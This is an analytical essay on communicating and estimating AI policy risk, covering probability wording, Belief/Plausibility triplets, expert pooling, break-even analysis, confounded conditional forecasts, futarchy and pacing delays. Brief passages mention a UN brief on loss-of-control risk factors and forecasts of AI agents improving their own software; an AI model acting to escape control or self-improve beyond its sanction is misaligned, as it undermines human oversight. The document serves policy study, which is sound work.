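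Words with ranges are still inadequate when a decision depends on where in the range the probability lies. For example, the official who gave the reporting law a 30% chance of working faces a cost of $10 million, a benefit of $50 million if the law works and damage of $40 million if it backfires. This official cannot decide how to vote after being told that the law is "very unlikely (5–20%)" to backfire, because the expected gain is $3 million (15 − 2 − 10) at 5% but minus $3 million (15 − 8 − 10) at 20%.

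Words like "likely" are also ambiguous when applied to a chain of events. If companies are "likely" to report incidents and the office is then "likely" to get weaknesses fixed, the chance of both is anywhere from 30% (0.55 × 0.55) to 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so the law could be either "unlikely" or "likely" to work.

### How two international assessments of AI do it

Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* mostly expresses confidence in ordinary words. It describes the evidence for some risks as robust and the evidence for others as resting on modelling, laboratory studies or theory, and it points out gaps for later researchers to fill. It presents four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It calls all four "plausible", gives none a probability and reports little agreement among experts on which is most likely. A minister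 therefore can't tell whether to prepare for a 5% chance of acceleration or a 40% chance.

Where the papers give probabilities, they attribute each one to a particular group. In one pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who have strong records on many kinds of questions, gave 8%. In another study, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by 2030.

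AI has already improved sooner than the second forecast predicted. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, put the best FrontierMath score at 88% in its July preliminary report. The two figures may not cover exactly the same problems, and one surprise does not show that the forecasters were badly calibrated. But readers can compare the forecast with the result, whereas nothing that happens by 2030 could show that it was wrong to call all four scenarios plausible.

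The UN panel also relies on plain language. It lists subjects it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about, including AI's effects on jobs and how well governance measures work in practice. The report represents a "broad consensus" among the panel's 40 members, none of whom has to endorse every point. Readers therefore can't tell which findings nearly all members accept and which a large minority doubts. The IPCC's scale for agreement would help, and the panel could add it without estimating probabilities.

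In September the panel released a brief on the Hugging Face attack, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later. It does not predict a severe loss of control or treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. A single probability cannot express that position well, because it leaves out the strength of the evidence.

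### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (May 2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology proposes putting numbers on the evidence as well. Lohn recommends that officials keep asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, but also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

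He begins with a six-sided die. You have seen one side with a star and two blank sides, and know nothing about the other three. Three different numbers could describe your view of the next roll.

- *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side of the six certainly has a star, so Belief in a star is 1/6, or about 17%.
- *Plausibility* is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6, or about 67%.
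- Probability, on the assumption that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, is 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star.

The gap between 17% and 67% measures ignorance about the hidden sides. If you saw them all, the three numbers would be the same. Lohn thinks AI catastrophes are like this die with most of its sides hidden, so ignorance matters much more than chance.

He records each judgement as a triplet, [C, N, I], whose values add up to 1. C is the certainty that the event will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is the ignorance. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N, or C + I.

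Belief works well for testimony. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, you have 80% Belief that the accused is guilty. The other 20% is the chance that the testimony is worthless, which would not be evidence of innocence. The same reasoning applies when an engineer reports that a company hid an incident.

Lohn also uses triplets to reinterpret a well-known disagreement. In one study, a group of sceptics gave a 0.1% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and a concerned group gave 25%. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group. They would then disagree about the evidence against catastrophe, and more research on the evidence for it would not address their disagreement. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the groups for triplets. Lohn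 notes that their stated reasons suggest their Beliefs differed as well.

### Combining two experts

An official who hears from two experts has to combine their views. Lohn imagines one who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. The result depends heavily on what they think about the remaining 85% and 80%. If it is all ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Combining them as independent evidence raises belief in catastrophe to 0.32, because each expert has a reason to expect it and neither has a reason against it.

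Suppose instead that neither expert is ignorant of anything, so the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them term by term gives three quantities:

- Both point to catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
- They conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

*Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.03 / (1 − 0.29), or about 0.042, for Belief, Plausibility and probability alike. *Yager's rule* counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29, or 0.32.

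*Logarithmic pooling* with equal weights multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root. Catastrophe gets √(0.15 × 0.2), about 0.173, and no catastrophe gets √(0.85 × 0.8), about 0.825. Dividing each by their sum, so that the probabilities add to 1, gives catastrophe a pooled probability of about 0.17.

| Rule | What it assumes | Combined view of catastrophe |
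|---|---|---|
| Dempster's | The experts have independent evidence, and conflict between them can be discarded. | 0.042 |
| Yager's | The experts have independent evidence, and conflict between them is a sign of ignorance. | Belief 0.03, Plausibility 0.32 |
| Logarithmic pooling | The experts are interpreting the same evidence. | 0.17 |

The rules' answers differ by a factor of four mainly because they rest on different assumptions about whether the experts' evidence is independent. If both experts read the same articles, the second adds an interpretation but no new facts, and a compromise near 17% is reasonable. If each ran separate tests and found reasons to doubt a catastrophe, their combined evidence is stronger than either's alone, and the answer should be lower than either expert's figure.

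Dempster's rule also contains a hidden assumption about where the experts started. When there is no ignorance, it gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem would for two experts who both started from a 50% chance and moved down. If they had instead both started from 1% and moved up, on separate evidence, to 15% and 20%, the initial odds of a catastrophe would have been 1 to 99. The first expert's evidence would have multiplied those odds by about 17.5 and the second's by about 24.8. Together they would raise the odds to about 4.4 to 1, a probability of 81%, compared with 4% if both experts had started from 50%.

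Because experts on AI risk read many of the same papers and few of them started at 50%, logarithmic pooling is the safest default of the three for combining their estimates. Lohn writes that the order in which experts join the pool does not matter, but this is true only if each expert keeps the same weight throughout. If a third expert says 60%, pooling the first two with equal weights, and then pooling the result equally with the third, gives 36%. Starting with the second and third and then adding the first gives 25%. Giving each expert a weight of one third from the start gives 29%, whatever the order.

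An analyst can also discount experts for unreliability. If the analyst considers both only 30% reliable, their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's and Yager's rules then give similar Beliefs of 0.078 and 0.076, both higher than either expert's discounted Belief. Without the discount, both rules gave a Belief lower than either expert's. Discounting the experts therefore raised the combined Belief in a catastrophe. Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange results and that none is always the best choice.

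### Turning a triplet back into a probability

A decision-maker may want a single number. Lohn calculates it as C/(C + N), which leaves out the third value, ignorance. For the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], this gives 0.001/0.004, or 25%.

Lohn's formula assumes that the unknown evidence will turn out like the known evidence. In a footnote, he instead explains that ignorance is in effect a uniform prior of 0.5, meaning that whatever is unknown counts as equally likely to go either way. This explanation does not hold, because the two methods agree only when there is no ignorance or when the evidence for and against is equally strong. Splitting the ignorance evenly gives 0.001 + 0.996/2, or 49.9%. For the die, an even split gives 1/6 + 1/4, or about 42%, while Lohn's formula gives 1/3.

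That is reasonable for a die with half its sides showing, but much less so when someone knows 0.4% of what they would need to know. The formula gives a probability of 100% for a triplet of [0.001, 0, 0.999], which represents very little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it.

The choice of method also affects the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned group. With an even split, the triplets that Lohn suggests for them give about 25% and 50% instead of 0.1% and 25%, which removes most of the disagreement the triplets were meant to explain. A triplet is a useful record of what an expert knows, but an analyst who needs a probability should ask the expert for one.

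### The case for plain probabilities

Plain probabilities have two practical advantages: anyone can check them against results, and they can go straight into an expected value.

Belief and Plausibility are hard to act on and hard to test. Suppose an expert's triplet for the reporting law working is [0.1, 0.3, 0.6], which gives a Belief of 10% and a Plausibility of 70%. With the same cost and benefit as before and no chance of damage, the expected gain is minus $5 million at 10% and plus $25 million at 70%. The official needs a rule for treating ignorance, and the triplet does not supply one. If the law fails, nobody can say that the expert was wrong, because a range of 10% to 70% is consistent with either result.

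Lohn concedes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities and that Belief and Plausibility may prove less accurate. He adds that the two measures may prove more accurate where it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of the expert's claim. Settling the matter would take more AI catastrophes than he hopes will ever happen. He proposes the change mainly to help people think and talk about risk more clearly, rather than to improve accuracy. He objects that a single probability mixes up how likely something is with how much anyone knows about it.

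This reply works well for human extinction but poorly for most of what a policy analyst has to judge, such as whether a bill will pass or whether companies will report on time. Lohn's two extra questions are worth asking in both cases, but an expert can answer them in a few sentences, and the analyst loses little by leaving out the triplets.

### What a range can mean

A range is a compromise between a single number and a vague word, but authors often don't say what their range covers. A range for a quantity can have an exact meaning. "The office will receive 20 to 90 reports in its first year, with 80% confidence" means that about eight in ten ranges given with that confidence should contain the true figure.

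A range around a probability is harder to interpret. "A 40–75% chance of working" might show how much experts disagree, which would be a reason to find out why. It might instead show how much the author thinks another month of research could change the estimate, which might be a reason to fund that research. An author who means the second can write "60%, though a month of interviews could move me to 40% or 75%".

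Ranges across published studies need the most care. The UN panel reports estimates of AI's economic effect that run from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a tenfold rise in output if machines take over nearly all work. These estimates come from models with different assumptions, so the ends of the range are not the limits of what could happen, and the middle is not a best guess.

### Choosing a form

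For a legislator or a general reader, it is usually best to use a word with its range in brackets, then describe the evidence in a separate sentence: "If adopted, the law is likely (55–80%) to work. The evidence for this is weak and comes mostly from data-breach laws." The range should be in the same sentence as the word every time, even if this looks clumsy. If a legislator's vote would change somewhere inside the range, they need the author's actual number.

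A funder comparing several grants needs a single probability for each step a grant's success depends on, so that the probabilities can be multiplied. Rounding to the nearest five percentage points is usually precise enough. Any claim that someone will check later also needs a number, along with a date and a clear test of success. For example, instead of "likely to improve reporting", which can't be scored, a proposal could say "a 70% chance that the office receives at least 20 reports by the end of 2028".

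An international panel that summarises research for many governments often won't be able to agree on probabilities, and shouldn't invent them. It can still grade the evidence and agreement behind each finding, as the IPCC does. For a possible catastrophe, an adviser should give a probability and then answer Lohn's two questions in words. An official who is told "About 2%, but I have seen little evidence either way" should pay for research or cheap precautions. An official who is told "About 2%, after extensive testing" might be justified in moving on to another risk.

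The recommendation should be graded separately from the evidence for it. An author who writes "we strongly recommend encrypting the reports, on weak evidence, because it is cheap and a leak could be disastrous" gives readers three claims they can dispute separately. A reader who discovers that encryption would cost $20 million can tell which claim is wrong.

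## Estimate what a policy would change

A foundation deciding whether to fund a campaign for the reporting bill needs an estimate of the law's effect as well as the analyst's 60% chance that it would work. That means estimating how much harm the law would prevent and how much of that depends on the foundation's money. Nobody can measure either quantity in advance, but the analyst can split the effect into causal steps, put a number on each and find out which numbers the answer depends on.

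### From a grant to a smaller risk

Suppose the foundation cares about one outcome, a major AI accident or attack that would cause $100 billion in damage. The numbers below are invented. They replace the earlier ones, which included an underived value of $50 million for the law's success.

1. The grant raises the chance of enactment by 5 percentage points, say from 50% to 55%.
2. If the bill passes, officials and companies carry it out as drafted with probability 0.6. Otherwise it changes nothing.
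3. If they carry it out, the law has a 0.3 chance of cutting the yearly probability of the major harm by 0.2 points. It has a 0.2 chance of raising that probability by 0.1 point, because firms stop looking for incidents they would have to report. The remaining 0.5 is the chance that it makes no difference.

The third link has an average effect of 0.3 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.1 = −0.04 percentage points a year. The effect of the whole chain is 0.05 × 0.6 × (−0.04) = −0.0012 percentage points a year. Multiplying that by $100 billion gives a value of about $1.2 million a year.

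The 5 points in the first link are the difference between a future with the grant and one without it. If another foundation would pay for the same campaign anyway, the true figure is close to zero. If the bill would pass two years later without the grant, the benefit lasts only two years.

The 0.6 chance of proper implementation must apply to the cases in which the grant changes the outcome of the vote. A bill that barely passes after a long campaign may get a smaller budget than one that passes easily, so its chance could be 0.3, which would halve the value of the grant. The 0.2-point cut also needs a baseline. Lowering a yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% removes a fifth of it, which is ambitious for a reporting law, but hardly anyone would believe that such a law could remove four-fifths of the risk by lowering it from 0.25% to 0.05%.

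The chain should also include costs. If the reporting office costs $10 million a year, a 5-point rise in the chance of enactment adds $500,000 a year to expected public spending. That leaves $700,000 of the $1.2 million, before subtracting the cost of the grant.

The cost of the harm is also a guess, and it depends on which incidents are counted. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites scenarios, based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, in which a single AI incident costs from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson expects such incidents to become a normal part of using AI and thinks their total cost could reduce its benefits. A chain that counts only a $100 billion disaster leaves these smaller incidents out. If they cost $5 billion a year altogether, a law that prevented 1% of that damage would save $50 million a year, compared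 with $40 million from its effect on the major harm. An analyst who counted only the disaster because it is frightening would miss more than half of the law's benefit.

### Where the answer changes sign

Changing one assumption at a time shows which guesses deserve more work.

| Changed assumption | Effect of the grant on yearly risk, in points | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0012 | $1.2 million |
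| The grant adds 1 point to the chance of enactment | −0.00024 | $240,000 |
| The chance of proper implementation is 0.3 | −0.0006 | $600,000 |
| The harm would cost $10 billion | −0.0012 | $120,000 |
| A backfire adds 0.3 points to the risk | 0 | $0 |
| A backfire adds 0.5 points to the risk | +0.0012 | −$1.2 million |

A mistake about the backfire can make the grant harmful, while mistakes about enactment, implementation or the price of the harm can only make it more or less valuable. The law's average effect is a benefit of 0.06 points minus 0.2 times the size of the backfire, so the law does harm on average once the backfire exceeds 0.3 points. If the chance of a backfire is 0.4 instead of 0.2, that threshold falls to 0.15 points.

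The foundation should pay more attention to this threshold than to the $1.2 million, which is the product of several guesses that could each be wrong by a factor of three. The foundation would also have to correct for the noise in each estimate before comparing that figure with those for other grants. To investigate whether the backfire is likely to reach the threshold, it could ask security engineers whether firms cut back on monitoring after other disclosure laws came in. It could also ask the campaign to add a minimum standard of monitoring to the bill. If that standard removed the backfire entirely, the grant would be worth $1.8 million a year instead of $1.2 million. If the backfire would otherwise have been 0.5 points, the standard would turn a loss of $1.2 million a year into a gain of $1.8 million.

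The size of the backfire is also uncertain, and using the median can mislead. Suppose a backfire has an 80% chance of adding 0.05 points to the risk and a 20% chance of adding 1 point. An analyst who uses the median, 0.05, will value the grant at $1.5 million a year. Using the average, 0.24, gives only $360,000. Analysts should use the average here and examine the rare bad cases most closely.

### Break-even analysis

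When nobody can sensibly estimate how well a policy would work, analysts can use *break-even analysis* to calculate how well it would have to work to justify its cost. The earlier case for encrypting incident reports was a small example of this.

RAND researchers applied the method in March 2026 to a major national research programme on trustworthy AI. They examined whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a summary on the public discussion site Society Speaks.

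The simplest version of the calculation divides the programme's $10 billion cost by the damage it might prevent. The damage figures here are illustrative.

| Damage from the harm | Reduction in its probability needed to break even |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 points |
| $1 trillion | 1 point |
| $10 trillion | 0.1 point |

If the trillion-dollar harm has a 5% chance of happening over the period that the research could affect, the programme breaks even by removing a fifth of the risk. If the chance is only 0.5%, removing the risk completely would save an expected $5 billion, so the programme cannot pay for itself by reducing this risk, however good the research is.

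This approach is attractive because nobody has to predict what the research will discover. Two officials can both support the programme even if one thinks it would remove a third of the risk and the other thinks two-thirds, because both figures are above a fifth. They still have to agree roughly on the damage and on the risk without the programme.

The method gets less useful as the harm gets larger. If an analyst values a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, a $10 billion programme needs to cut its probability by only 0.001 percentage points to break even. Almost any programme appears to achieve that, but nobody can tell whether a particular one does. The simple calculation also ignores side effects. If badly defined safety research could do harm, as Muehlhauser warned, the calculation would need a second term, like the one for the reporting law's backfire. And a programme that breaks even may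 still be a worse use of $10 billion than another.

The reporting law would cost $10 million a year to run, and the harm is $100 billion, so the break-even point is 0.01 points a year. Once enacted, the law has an expected effect of 0.6 × 0.04, or 0.024 points, which is above break-even. It would stop paying for itself if the backfire exceeded about 0.22 points, and would become harmful on balance at 0.3.

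### How a correct forecast can mislead

An analyst could skip the chain and ask forecasters how likely a major harm is if the law passes and how likely it is if the law fails. These *conditional forecasts* can be perfectly accurate and still suggest that a good law is dangerous.

Imagine 1,000 possible worlds. In 300 of them AI is dangerous, and alarmed legislators pass the law 80% of the time. In the other 700 AI is fairly safe, and they pass it 20% of the time. The law always cuts the risk of a major harm by 30%, from 10% to 7% in dangerous worlds and from 1% to 0.7% in safe ones.

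| | Worlds with the law | Risk with the law | Worlds without the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 240 | 7% | 60 | 10% |
| Safe | 140 | 0.7% | 560 | 1% |
| All | 380 | 4.7% | 620 | 1.9% |

Forecasters who know all this, but not which kind of world they are in, should report a 4.7% risk with the law and 1.9% without it. Legislators who read those figures as the law's effect would vote against it, even though it lowers the risk in both kinds of world. The average risk would be 2.6% (0.3 × 7% + 0.7 × 0.7%) if the law passed everywhere and 3.7% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%) if it passed nowhere.

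The forecasts give the wrong direction for the law's effect because passing the law is a sign of danger. Of the worlds where it passes, 63% are dangerous, compared with 10% of those where it doesn't. The forecasters estimated P(harm | law), the probability of harm given that one observes the law. A legislator needs P(harm | do(law)), the probability of harm if someone imposes it.

The bias can also make a law look more effective than it is. A government careful enough to require incident reports may also spend more on computer security, so a forecaster would rightly expect less harm in that country even if nobody read the reports. Sometimes the outcome causes the policy. The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, gives the example of a climate treaty that does nothing. If rising emissions frighten voters into demanding the treaty, emissions will be higher in the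 worlds where countries sign it.

### Getting at the effect itself

In the invented example, the common cause is how dangerous AI is. An analyst who can identify it can ask for separate forecasts in each kind of world and average them using the original weights of 0.3 and 0.7 to get the correct 2.6% and 3.7%. Real common causes are harder to identify, because the analyst has to define "dangerous" so that someone can check it, and include everything else that influences both the vote and the harm. Dynomight adds that the analyst must leave out anything the policy changes. For example, if a law works by making developers fix weaknesses faster, holding the speed of those fixes constant would hide the law's benefit.

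Forecasters can avoid reverse causation by considering only whether the law passes next month and whether a disaster happens in the following five years, since the later disaster can't have caused the law. Legislators may still have passed the law because they saw the danger coming.

Making some decisions at random can break the link between danger and whether the law passes. Dynomight suggests announcing that a 20-sided die will be rolled. On 1 to 19, the decision-maker chooses freely and all bets are cancelled. On 20, a coin flip decides and the bets count. Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed using conditional markets for decisions, suggests a cheaper scheme in *Decision Selection Bias* on Overcoming Bias. A government would randomly reject about 5% of the changes it was going to accept, which is less alarming than randomly adopting changes it had rejected. For a law worth a net $14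 million a year once enacted (the $24 million benefit less the $10 million running cost), a 5% chance of rejection would cost an average of $700,000 a year.

A reader of Hanson's proposal asked whether the forecasts would have to be about the random rejections specifically. In the example above, they would. Random rejection would remove the law from 12 dangerous worlds and 7 safe ones. If forecasters considered every world without the law, those 19 would be combined with the 620 that never passed it, and the forecast would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. If they considered only the 19, they should forecast 6.7%, compared with 4.7% where the law survived, and the law would correctly appear to help. The problem mostly goes away in the kind of market Hanson has in mind, which makes the decision itself, because once prices show that a proposal is about to win, random rejection is nearly the only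 way it can lose.

When a single vote decides whether a bill passes, the outcome is close to random. Hanson has proposed election markets that count only if the result is nearly tied, and an analyst could similarly estimate what would follow if a bill passed or failed by one vote. Dynomight objects that a close result can have consequences of its own. For example, a law that passes by one vote might face repeal the following year.

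A foundation has more freedom and could fund five of ten equally promising state campaigns, chosen at random. Comparing the funded and unfunded campaigns would show within a year or two whether its money gets bills passed, though ten states are too few to show any effect on rare disasters.

The easiest remedy is to ask a panel of experts about the intervention directly: "Suppose a coin toss imposed this law on developers tomorrow, with everything else unchanged. How likely would a major harm be in the next five years?" Nobody can score their answers later, because the coin toss never happens, so the analyst should also ask for their reasoning.

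### The dispute over letting markets decide

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a probability of about 30%. A conditional market returns everyone's money unless some other event happens first. Hanson proposed in 1999 that such markets could advise decision-makers, and he later named their use in government *futarchy*. One market would forecast harm with the reporting law and another would forecast it without the law, and the government would choose the option with less forecast harm.

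Anders_H (2015) pointed out in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* that such markets estimate non-causal probabilities, so they could lead a society to the wrong decision. Hanson agrees that this can happen when decision-makers know something traders don't, and one of his answers is to let the market make the decision. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight uses an example with two coins to argue that this doesn't work either. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B has either two heads or two tails, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it has two heads. Traders buy contracts on each coin that pay $1 if it lands heads. The organiser flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price and refunds the contracts on the other.

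Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn before the market closes whether coin B is the heads coin or the tails coin should pay more for B. If it is the tails coin, the contract's price collapses and they get their money back, and if it is the heads coin, they collect a dollar. They risk almost nothing, so a contract on B is worth nearly $1 until they find out which coin it is.

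Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders did bid B far above A, but that the prices were right when the market closed, a day after the organiser revealed the truth. Dynomight then described a version in which the prices stay wrong to the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes without warning and the same chance that the truth comes out. The two events are equally likely to come first, so a fair price p for coin B satisfies p = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41p), which gives about 74 cents. If the market closes first, B is therefore flipped, even though it is the worse coin.

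Hanson accepts that both sets of prices are badly biased, but calls the flaw minor because it arises only when new information arrives after traders set prices and before someone decides. He would avoid this by letting insiders trade, announcing the time of the decision and running a new market just before it. Where the right time to decide is unclear, each market would include the option of waiting.

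Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout rule can fix a market that always cancels bets when the price falls below some level. Two traders may agree about everything except what would happen in the cancelled cases. They expect the same payout, so they will bid the same amount, and the price cannot reflect their disagreement. The solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that forecasters then have reason to be truthful, provided the organiser also scales up the payouts for unlikely choices. They do not always have that reason when the option with the highest forecast is automatically chosen. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a plan to use this method when selecting scientific studies to repeat. If a study has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, successful bets on it pay ten times as much, so traders have as much reason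 to think about it as about a likely one.

Getting honest forecasts this way requires the decision-maker to sometimes choose an option that market prices rate as worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) tries to avoid this by having traders forecast a proxy for the consequences that the organiser can observe whatever it decides. For an incident-reporting law, it is hard to think of a proxy that is both observable whether or not the law passes and closely tied to the risk of catastrophe. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* objects more broadly that randomising recovers causal estimates only by breaking the link between prices and decisions. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw*, which defends a scheme of this kind, objects that the scheme covers only decisions by people who agree to take part.

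That last objection matters most for AI laws. Hanson's safeguards could work for a foundation that controls its own grants and can announce when it will decide. A legislature will keep learning until it votes, won't trade in the market and won't let a random draw override its decision. An analyst forecasting the effects of its laws should treat conditional prices as observational evidence, as Dynomight recommends.

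### An early attempt from 2023

In 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop to find the policies that would most reduce existential risk from AI. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes the method. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030, and experts named developments that could lead to each. Teams of experts and professional forecasters then estimated how likely various policies were, and how likely bad outcomes were with and without those policies. About 20 people took part, with five or six answering a typical question, and Aldred warned readers to expect only low to moderate resilience from the forecasts.

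One question was whether AI agents would improve the software around their own models. The median forecast was 90% without restrictions on models' access to their own APIs and 67% with them. The group put the chance of such restrictions by 2027 at 7%, and Aldred concluded that raising this chance could be a high-impact intervention.

This treats a 23-point gap between two conditional forecasts as the effect of a policy, but other answers from the workshop suggest that it may not be. The group gave a 5% chance that the US would adopt both API restrictions and export controls on models, so about five in seven of the worlds with API restrictions would also have export controls. The forecast for self-improvement was 60% with both policies and 67% across all worlds with API restrictions, which implies about 85% with API restrictions alone ((5 × 60 + 2 × 85) / 7 is roughly 67). API restrictions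 alone would then be associated with a drop of only about 5 points. Medians from a handful of people may not be consistent with one another, so the 85% is not a reliable estimate either. But anyone relying on the 23 points should first have asked the group about API restrictions without export controls.

The workshop also produced direct evidence of a common cause. Participants gave US limits on computing power a 30% chance by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe happened first, and 10% if it didn't. If frightening events make restrictions more likely, worlds with restrictions will tend to be more dangerous, and simply comparing them with worlds without restrictions will make the restrictions look less useful than they are. A government that restricts AI may also be more competent in other ways, which would make the restrictions look more useful than they are. The forecasts cannot show which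 bias is larger.

### Estimates of pacing in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

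The next day the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thought slightly too low. That is only about 5% to 7% of the six-week delay. The company's other research continues during the delay.

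The group used the same model to compare this with "waiting periods", during which a developer may not use a new AI model to help build better ones.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| A 60–90 day wait from January 2027, for every improvement | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

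These are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. Anthropic has committed to the 14-day wait only as an experiment.

The group changed one input in a model and recorded the difference in the output, so no hidden common cause can distort the comparison. But the estimates are only as accurate as the model, and nobody can observe when the capabilities would have arrived without the delay. The estimates also measure only one benefit, which is how long the capabilities are postponed. Six weeks spent protecting an AI model from theft could be worthwhile even if it postponed nothing, so two to three days is a poor summary of the whole decision.

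In December, a panel from the Swift Centre, a group of professional forecasters, considered the broader question of whether deliberate pacing, voluntary or required by law, would delay TED-AI by a year or more. TED-AI is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The panel put the chance at 19%. Oscar reports the results for Macroscopic Ventures, which commissioned them, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*.

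The forecasters disagreed about how long a slowdown could last. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would become a two-year delay ranged from 17% to 80%, largely because they differed on how fast China would catch up and how likely a deal with China was. Some thought that a month of delay might already be guaranteed.

The panel's pooled forecast has a median delay of about four months and a mean of about eight. Oscar then added this forecast to the AI Futures Project's dates for TED-AI without extra pacing, which made the median date seven to nine months later. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is close or far away, but Oscar doubts this. Longer timelines give governments more time to pass laws, while shorter ones make the need more obvious, and Oscar expects the first effect to be stronger. The panel's answers fit that view. Four forecasters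 gave a 25–30% chance that government-mandated pacing would cause a delay of at least one month, four gave 55–70%, and the lower group tended to expect TED-AI soonest.

An invented example shows how the assumption can understate the chance of early arrival. Suppose TED-AI is equally likely to be one year or five years away without pacing, and that pacing would delay it by at least a year. If pacing has a 19% chance in both cases, the probability that TED-AI arrives within 18 months is 0.5 × 0.81, or about 41%. If the chance is 8% on the short timeline and 30% on the long one, the average is still 19%, but the probability of arrival within 18 months rises to 46%, because pacing is less likely to protect people when they have less time to prepare.

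Oscar also warns against estimating total risk by combining the chance of pacing with the risk under pacing and the risk without it. More dangerous worlds are more likely to see frightening incidents and therefore pacing, so the worlds without pacing are safer than average. In the 1,000 worlds above, the law passes in 38%. Combining that with the causal estimates gives 0.38 × 2.6% + 0.62 × 3.7%, or about 3.3%. Using the conditional forecasts instead gives the true total, 0.38 × 4.7% + 0.62 × 1.9%, or 2.9%. Conditional forecasts are therefore right for predicting how much harm to expect, though they would mislead a legislator deciding how to vote.

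## Ask experts what would work and read their answers

The case for funding the reporting campaign depended most on the backfire, the extra risk if companies look less hard for incidents they would have to report. Nobody has measured it, but security engineers, former regulators and company lawyers may know something about it. *Expert elicitation* means asking such people in a structured way when there is little data.

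An analyst could phone five experts and average their answers. But the five might each have a different question in mind, defer to the most famous among them or all work for companies that the law would bind. Most elicitation procedures try to prevent this with roughly the same steps:

1. Define the decision that the answers should inform.
2. Write questions that later events can settle.
3. Choose a panel with different backgrounds and interests.
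4. Collect each expert's estimate in private.
5. Show everyone the group's estimates and reasons.
6. Let the experts revise their estimates, again in private.
7. Report how far the answers spread as well as the middle one.

### From the decision to the questions

The foundation must decide whether to fund the campaign and whether to insist that the bill set a minimum standard of monitoring. In the invented example, the law did harm on average once the backfire exceeded 0.3 percentage points a year, so the foundation needs to know whether experts expect a backfire that large. Asking them "Is incident reporting a good idea?" would not help with either decision.

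Few people could answer that directly. They might do better with a smaller question: "If a coin toss imposed this law tomorrow, how many of the ten largest developers would have fewer people looking for incidents a year later?" No coin toss will impose the law, so the answers can't be checked against what happens. The foundation should therefore add questions that events will settle, such as "Will California's first annual summary of incident reports, if it appears by the end of 2027, count at least ten critical safety incidents?" An expert who does badly on several of these deserves less trust on the questions that can't be checked.

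Experts can also help find the questions to ask. In one project, interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions whose answers would change people's minds about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own forecasts of human extinction. The questions due to resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

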